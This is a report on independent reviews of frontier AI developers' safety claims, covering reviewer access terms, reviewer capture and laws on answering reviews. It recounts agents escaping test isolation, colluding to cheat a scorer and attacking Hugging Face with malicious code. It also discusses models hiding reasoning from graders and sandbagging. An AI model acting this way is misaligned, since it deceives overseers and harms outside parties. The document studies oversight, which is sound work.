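OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the general offer, under which reviewers may get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with researchers, depending on the question. They can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Zvi quotes many of the individual terms.

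Apollo Research will investigate whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. It will send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not trigger it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, Apollo will get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI can limit access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

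Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

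Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This rule reasonably protects against publishing a casual remark that Apollo misunderstood. However, if only a few people could have known the fact, asking OpenAI to confirm it may reveal who talked.

**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR gets checkpoints from the run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records, and it can set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on another study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

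**Transluce**, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. It has six weeks and access to selected public and unreleased models, test results, safety case documents and some researchers. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn how well OpenAI tested those. The two also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

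**Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether they are safe.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four reviewers |
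|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate, narrower question for each reviewer |
| Duration | In place since October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Resources selected for each question, without Slack |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
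| Contact with staff | Staff may share as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | For Apollo, approved employees only, unless OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in predefined categories | After OpenAI redacts confidential information, with nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Challenging redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

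Anthropic's terms are better for the reviewer in almost every row. OpenAI's narrower questions have an advantage, because others can more easily tell whether a reviewer answered them. But as Zvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which someone inside the company is unusually well placed to judge.

METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no report from the team embedded at Anthropic, and OpenAI's four reviewers signed only later that month. So the best test of reviewers working on a developer's premises is still an investigation from the summer.

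### Six days with the Hugging Face evidence

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store and used it to look for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

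OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI responded. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope.

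The investigators' visit was meant to last two days. They had about 285 transcripts, and later learned that OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample over-represented agents that took part in the attack. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check this set, they traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

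The reviewers had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had coordinated much of the work. If they had left after two days, they would have published with a skewed sample and without knowing what "PHASEONE" meant.

Even six days was far too short to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If they averaged just one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits, and checked what they could by hand.

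The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that contained serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

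A worse problem was that Sol had taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were its own. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Future investigators could have a model from a different developer re-read a sample of the transcripts. If OpenAI didn't want to send them to a competitor, it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

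The investigation still produced a detailed account of what the agents had done. It runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. They could establish much of what happened in six days because their questions were narrow and nearly all the records survived. That would not have been enough time to work out why training had produced such agents, even if OpenAI had allowed the question.

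A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents. The investigators were more positive. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and answering their requests for more data, and OpenAI could indeed have stuck to the original two days.

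### Whether staff will talk

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four reviewers seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack. The terms Zvi quotes are consistent with the count of two, since they mention access to researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire. Tomek Korbak, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

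OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded reviews and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Reviewers can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Both options are useful, but they require the reviewer to go through the company. Employees probably won't report a problem that managers have ignored if those managers will hear about the conversation first. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion in October to prevent leaks was having employees watch embedded reviewers as they work, which would also discourage employees from reporting problems.

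Korbak's case may make staff even more cautious. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

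OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly given confidential information to one such organisation.

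OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what they may tell a reviewer, so their safest choice is to say very little. The three warned OpenAI's leaders about this chilling effect in an open letter.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving its staff a written rule. Anthropic's rule is a good example because an employee can remember three excluded categories and assume that everything else is allowed. OpenAI could also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake in answering a reviewer's question. It says it is already "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it would give up little by putting this in writing. It could also let reviewers interview staff privately, as METR proposed.

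### Too few people

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Large banks have teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Reviewers with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with them.

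He is right if the question is whether the whole company is safe. Six people reading internal reports all day will miss most of what happens at a company where AI agents do much of the work, and the Hugging Face investigation shows the risks of asking other AI agents to do the reading. But a single reviewer found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Six people are enough to investigate a few important questions well, provided they choose the questions and say which ones they did not investigate.

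METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money may not be its main constraint. It still has to find people who can do the work and whom a developer will allow inside the company.

### Reviewers who come to think like insiders

Reviewers who spend months alongside a company's staff may start to see risks the way the staff do. Bank regulators are familiar with this problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one supervisor told him that the "capture set in" within three weeks. The hope of a job at the company can have a similar effect. In 2004, a US Senate inquiry found that the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money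 laundering, and later took a senior post there. Congress then made senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they had overseen.

There is no sign that this has happened to METR's team at Anthropic, which had barely started, but one of the rules there could make it more likely. Clubic reports that the team works in isolation and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the team can talk most freely with Anthropic's employees. METR learned from its Frontier Risk Report that new considerations came up once more colleagues could discuss the evidence. Anthropic could let two or three METR staff who never visit the office read the team's drafts under the same confidentiality agreement.

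The usual remedy is to rotate the reviewers. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down from that audit after five years, and AI companies change fast enough that a shorter limit would make sense. But a completely new team would start slowly, as any newly selected reviewer does.

Staggering the changes would keep most of the old team's knowledge. If METR replaced one of its six people every four months, each would stay for two years, and once the cycle was running, five of the six would always have at least four months' experience there. The replacements would still share METR's general outlook, so Anthropic should eventually bring in people from another organisation as well.

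Most of OpenAI's reviewers will leave too soon to need rotation, but short agreements put pressure on reviewers to soften their findings in order to get another agreement. Transluce will write its first assessment when it and OpenAI intend to do a second, with broader access, but have not committed to it. OpenAI could remove that pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report.

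## Reviewing the developer's own safety argument

Reviewers, whether or not they work inside the company, can also judge the developer's written argument that its models are safe. This argument may be a risk report about all the company's models or a safety case for a single system. Reviewers assess whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion and look for what the developer has left out. This is broader than a methodology review, in which they assess whether a single experiment could detect a danger.

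Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows outside experts safety material it can't publish, and has them share their evidence and reasoning. Most readers will never see that material, so they need to know how the experts reached their conclusions.

### Working through an argument

A reviewer might proceed like this:

1. List every claim that the conclusion depends on, including unstated ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this fairly easy. Its argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims, two of which break down into four smaller ones.
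2. Trace each claim to its evidence, and note which evidence would overturn the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.
3. Record whether you checked each fact yourself, saw it in an internal document or took the developer's word for it.
4. Send written questions, starting with those whose answers could change the conclusion. Ask how the developer knows, as well as what it believes.
5. Interview staff in private, preferably people who haven't seen the company's official answers.
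6. Ask for an attestation of any important fact you can't check. Employees should be able to read it, since someone who knows better may object.
7. State whether you think the developer is right, and separately whether its report shows that it is right. Say how confident you are in each.

Tracing the evidence can reveal that several reasons depend on the same assumption. In the August report, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four smaller claims support this, and each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reader might start with a 20% estimate of the chance of hidden misalignment, then see four findings that are each twice as likely if the model is safe. If the findings are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. But if all four depend on the assumption that the model can't recognise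 a test, together they may be worth little more than one finding, which would leave the chance at about 11%. Anthropic's list of the report's limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Reviews with different evidence

Outside reviewers of three developers' safety arguments have had very different amounts of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) relied almost entirely on published material. OpenAI sent an unpublished draft to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). ("CoT" is chain of thought, and "RL" is reinforcement learning.) METR has read unredacted text and questioned staff for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

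| Review | Question | What the reviewers saw | Did the developer's conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Does Google DeepMind's safety case show that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm? | Published documents, plus a brief clarification from DeepMind | Not by the standard of a deployment decision |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Did accidentally grading models' reasoning make them harder to monitor? | A draft, and discussions with OpenAI staff | Mostly |
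| METR, October 2025 | Is the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, written answers and calls with staff | Yes, with some reservations |
| METR, May 2026 | Is the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research very low? | Anthropic's report and further non-public material | Yes, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

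The reviewers with the least access reached the harshest verdict. This may have been because they had to treat anything DeepMind hadn't published as missing, whereas METR could ask for it. Working closely with a developer may also make reviewers more lenient. The developers, models and arguments all differed, so we can't tell from four reviews which explanation is right.

### From a claim to a defect

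Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and attacking safety arguments. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method, so he had an interest in showing that it works.

The method breaks an argument into claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", which are doubts that, if true, would invalidate a claim or a step in the reasoning. The developer must answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case fails.

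DeepMind's case, published in 2025, claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned. DeepMind argued that this would take both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) and the stealth of a top human at evading oversight. It then tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short. One of the objections goes like this:

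1. DeepMind's claim about stealth rests on another claim, that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm.
2. DeepMind labels its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.
3. They looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.
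4. Nobody at either company needed to be stealthy. One bad change got through the ordinary checks.
5. A misaligned model might therefore cause severe harm without much stealth, so poor scores on stealth tests don't show that it is safe.

The objection is strong, but Knight Capital is the weaker of its two examples. DeepMind never defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both examples were accidents at other companies, so DeepMind could reply that Google's controls are better. It would then have to describe those controls and show that they catch a single bad change, which the published safety case doesn't do.

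Barrett and colleagues found several other gaps. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind wrote that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm, but its diagram stated without qualification that the model could not cause it. DeepMind also meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, during which it would be trying to improve its models' planning and their understanding of people, both of which make stealth easier. The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

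These findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. If it was only research, the reviewers held it to a very high standard. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, which made the review possible.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work. The reviewers used some of that time to reconstruct information DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the whole system and the ways it could fail. Many of their doubts arose when they first read the case individually. If they had been in direct contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing parts.

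A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reworks DeepMind's argument to rely mainly on oversight and other safeguards. Many defeaters that would refute an argument based on the model's inability are less damaging to the new version. But the new version needs strong evidence that the safeguards work, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary safeguards can fail.

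### When the evidence is missing

OpenAI had discovered that during part of the training of some recent models, the AI graders that scored a model's work could see its reasoning. Graders that penalise suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI concluded that this probably hadn't had much effect, because seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how easily the models could be monitored stayed about the same throughout.

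Redwood considered how all of this could be true and the conclusion still wrong. In its scenario, the model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and the grader penalised only those. The scores would hardly change overall, but the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The faulty grader affected 1.5% of attempts, so this scenario would involve 1.5 attempts in every 100,000. Reviewers' work also needs checking, as Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which appears to be a slip and makes the pressure on the model look ten times greater.

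Even the smaller share could matter if the training run was big enough. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the scenario would affect about 150 million of them. OpenAI knows the real number but treats it as commercially sensitive. Its staff also told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share the reason.

Redwood describes three ways to treat evidence that a reviewer can't see. A reviewer who assumes it supports the developer would find OpenAI's argument very reasonable. A reviewer who counts only the evidence provided would find the argument somewhat weaker, because OpenAI sometimes says something is fine without showing why. If the reviewer assumes OpenAI reported only what helped its case, the argument is not convincing at all. Redwood mostly took the second approach. Other reviewers should say which one they are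 using, because the choice can change their conclusion.

On that basis, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals, or that something similarly concerning had happened. These numbers are rough personal judgements, but they are much more informative than a statement that some uncertainty remains. OpenAI also improved its report by adding answers to Redwood's most important questions.

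### The answer that turned out to be wrong

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. METR began its official review of a draft on August 20 and published the result on October 28. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two.

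Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny, with a short explanation for each. METR asked, for example, whether the model had ever underperformed on purpose during training, whether it had any unusual abilities METR hadn't heard about, and whether training had penalised it for writing down misaligned thoughts. METR couldn't check most of the answers directly, so they are attestations.

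One of the answers turned out to be wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have misunderstood its own training, and there is no sign that anyone lied. It might not have discovered the mistake if METR had accepted the first answer.

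The correction mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model could learn not to write down misaligned goals, especially under this kind of pressure, and would then show very little sign of them. METR still considered the risk low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

Anthropic later had a similar problem with newer models. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who finds a mistake like this should therefore ask the developer to correct the report and explain what will prevent the next one.

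METR also tried to verify the checklist answers through interviews. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who hadn't seen the official answers and so couldn't repeat them. It had completed only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, a single interview would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and it would take seven interviews to have a better than even chance.

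METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or its supporting documents. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. Asking takes almost no effort, and METR could publish the reply, though not Anthropic's responses to the checklist.

### How a report changes under review

An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. Anthropic had therefore dealt with many of the issues before the public saw either document. The published report was better as a result, but it made Anthropic's first attempt look stronger than it was.

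In March 2026, METR showed readers both stages by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement with the first version was that the model's ability to recognise tests may have weakened the evidence that it was well behaved.

The two reviews METR published in May were about whether AI could automate research and development, and the original was much more critical. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about what Opus 4.6 could do, but the sample was small, the response options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests suggested that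 the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not consider that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it completely. This omission looks more serious now that METR has found Anthropic's progress accelerating. Anthropic's August report did address the issue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

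METR's updated review covers the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but METR tells readers to rely on the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good advice because, although readers learn more about the model from a corrected report, they can judge from the first draft how careful the developer is without help, and so how far to trust a report that nobody outside has reviewed. The drawback of reviewing promised corrections is that the developer may not make them as expected. METR said it would publish another update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

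### Starting from the developer's view

A reviewer who starts with the developer's report can easily adopt its view of what might go wrong. In its 2025 review, METR assessed nine sabotage routes that Anthropic had chosen. METR noticed that for two of them, Anthropic had concentrated on models doing safety research badly and paid too little attention to models steering it in the wrong direction. A route that the developer left out is harder to notice.

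Barrett and colleagues reduced this problem by working out their own routes to severe harm. In one, an employee mistakenly gives a model in a test environment powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. To cause severe harm, the model then needs hacking and planning skills, but not necessarily stealth or situational awareness, so DeepMind's tests can't rule this route out. Three months after they published, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The details differed, but a review limited to stealth and situational awareness could easily have missed the danger.

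The developer also defines the thresholds used in its safety argument. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. SecureBio is currently reviewing the August chapter on these weapons, and it should consider whether the models would have met the old threshold as well as whether they meet the new one. Otherwise it could confirm Anthropic's conclusion without showing readers how much that conclusion depends on the change in threshold.

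Anthropic's right to block this review is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rules, which do not let developers remove results for being unfavourable.

### Relying on good faith

METR acknowledged that in its 2025 review it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Barrett and colleagues also had to trust the developer, because they could examine DeepMind's reasoning but not the records behind its test results.

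An honest developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later found an 11-month gap in its biology filters, affecting 133 million chats with contractors, and downgraded its February verdict. Before that discovery, Anthropic could have sincerely but wrongly attested that the filters were on. The reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for logs or a live demonstration instead of relying on the developer's statement.

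Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. An AI reviewer can catch inconsistencies in a long document with little effort, but Anthropic trained Claude, and the section is partly about whether Anthropic's models might deceive people. Claude's review therefore can't replace one by an outside expert.

### Building a separate assessment

METR also wants outside reviewers to carry out their own risk assessments, which might consider different threats and use different methods from the developer's. They decide what could go wrong, what evidence would settle the question and how to get it, and can then compare their results with the developer's report.

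Comparing the developer's list of routes to catastrophe with the reviewer's can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose the developer lists nine routes and the reviewer lists eight, with six on both lists. If the two worked independently, a standard estimate of the total is 9 × 8 / 6, or 12. Together they have listed 11, so about one is missing. If only three routes matched, the estimate would be 24, with ten missing. The estimate will be too low if both sides tend to overlook the same routes.

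The obvious drawbacks are cost and time. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months reviewing one argument that someone else had written, and ran no tests. At $25,000 per person-month, that would cost about $100,000. A review that includes grey-box testing, internal documents and interviews could easily cost ten times as much, judging by the estimate of $1 million or more in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The developer's staff would also have to answer questions on subjects they hadn't prepared for. The work could take months, and by then the developer might have a newer model.

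Even a separate assessment has to rely on the developer for facts. METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest so far to being one, because METR organised it around its own questions instead of a company's argument. But the companies supplied much of the evidence, and METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

For most releases, a sensible compromise is for reviewers to spend the first week, before they open the developer's report, listing the dangers they would worry about and the evidence they would want to see. They can then review the report as usual and ask about anything on their list that it doesn't cover. A full separate assessment is worth the expense before a decision that can't be reversed, such as releasing the weights of a highly capable model.

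## Making the developer answer the review

A careful review can still have no effect on the developer's decisions, sometimes because it comes too late. Barrett and colleagues published their critique of the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2026, more than a year after the model became publicly available. Reviews done before a launch often start late too. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

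A review can also reach people who have no authority to act on it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. The commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice. A reviewer's report on an AI system could likewise fail to reach the people who decide whether to release it if the report goes to a safety team that can't stop the release.

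Even if the right people read the report in time, they can ignore it unless they have agreed to reply. METR had to ask OpenAI twice how it would decide whether gpt-oss had reached High capability, and OpenAI never shared the thresholds.

### A procedure for answering

The developer and the reviewer can agree on these steps before the review begins:

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the person who will make the decision, and send them the full report | The report stops with staff who can't delay the launch, or everyone later says that someone else decided |
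| Set a date for the report and the reply, both before the decision | The findings arrive when the developer has already committed itself |
| Answer every recommendation in writing | The developer adopts the easy ones and passes over the rest |
| Give reasons and evidence for each refusal | The developer rejects a serious warning with a vague phrase |
| Let the reviewer check the fixes later | The developer forgets a promised fix, or the fix doesn't work |

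US agencies already do part of this. When outsiders review a highly influential scientific assessment, OMB requires the agency to publish a written response that explains where it disagrees with them and what it will do.

A useful reply can be short:

> We accept Recommendation 3 and will repeat the virology test with web search switched on. We will send you the results by June 12, a week before the launch decision. We refuse Recommendation 4, which was to delay the release until the biology filter covers images, because the model misread most laboratory images in the attached tests. Our chief executive, who will make the launch decision, has read your recommendation and our reasons. You may test the model on images again on July 20.

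The reviewer might think the second answer is wrong, but can now say why.

Suppose the reviewer tests the model for 20 business days, the developer takes two weeks to reply, and the reviewer takes another week to judge the reply. The whole procedure takes seven weeks, so the developer has to hand over the model that long before deciding whether to release it. A reviewer with 14 days' notice would be halfway through the testing when the model came out.

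Developers can fairly object that a model may change a lot in seven weeks. The reviewer can start with an earlier checkpoint and send urgent findings as they come up, so the developer can answer some during testing. For a narrow methodology review, the developer might need only a few days to reply.

The later check is easy to neglect because it comes after the launch, so the contract should guarantee the reviewer enough access to do it.

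### What the law requires

In December 2026, developers face a mixture of laws, a bill and voluntary promises:

| Text | Legal force | Must the developer answer a reviewer's findings? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with a binding law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | No, unless the developer's own published framework commits it to answer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Yes, within 14 days |
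| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but a board committee should make sure that the company fixes problems |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No |

**The EU.** The AI Act obliges companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, but NPR notes that it only recommends using outsiders. The code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exemptions:

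- The new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the full risk assessment.
- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A developer that uses an exemption has to justify it to the EU's AI Office, which is a real safeguard. But for one exemption, the developer makes the safety comparison itself, and an outside evaluator might have found the new model more dangerous. The other exemption could reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, especially since, as Charnock and colleagues note, the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

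California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an audit, but with each new frontier model, these developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A developer that put the five steps above in its framework would therefore be legally required to take them. But the same rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

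**The FRONTIER Act.** The most detailed rules on responding to a review are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed reviewer, which would report at least every six months. After each report:

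1. The reviewer sends the report to the developer and the government simultaneously, so the developer can't get it softened before officials see it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing how it has carried out or will carry out the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the reviewer gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the reviewer's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

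Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day per violation. The government could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had made the fixes.

The bill doesn't explicitly require a developer to give reasons for refusing a recommendation, although a developer that gave none would risk an unfavourable opinion from the reviewer. It also doesn't tie the reports to launches, so a developer could release a new model months before the next report was due. If the reviewer found that the new model invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion, the reviewer would have to report this within seven days, but people might already be using the model.

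LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 and lists no later action as of September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews. Passing the bill could also remove some existing duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on outside audits of catastrophic risk, and names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

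### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing those risks.

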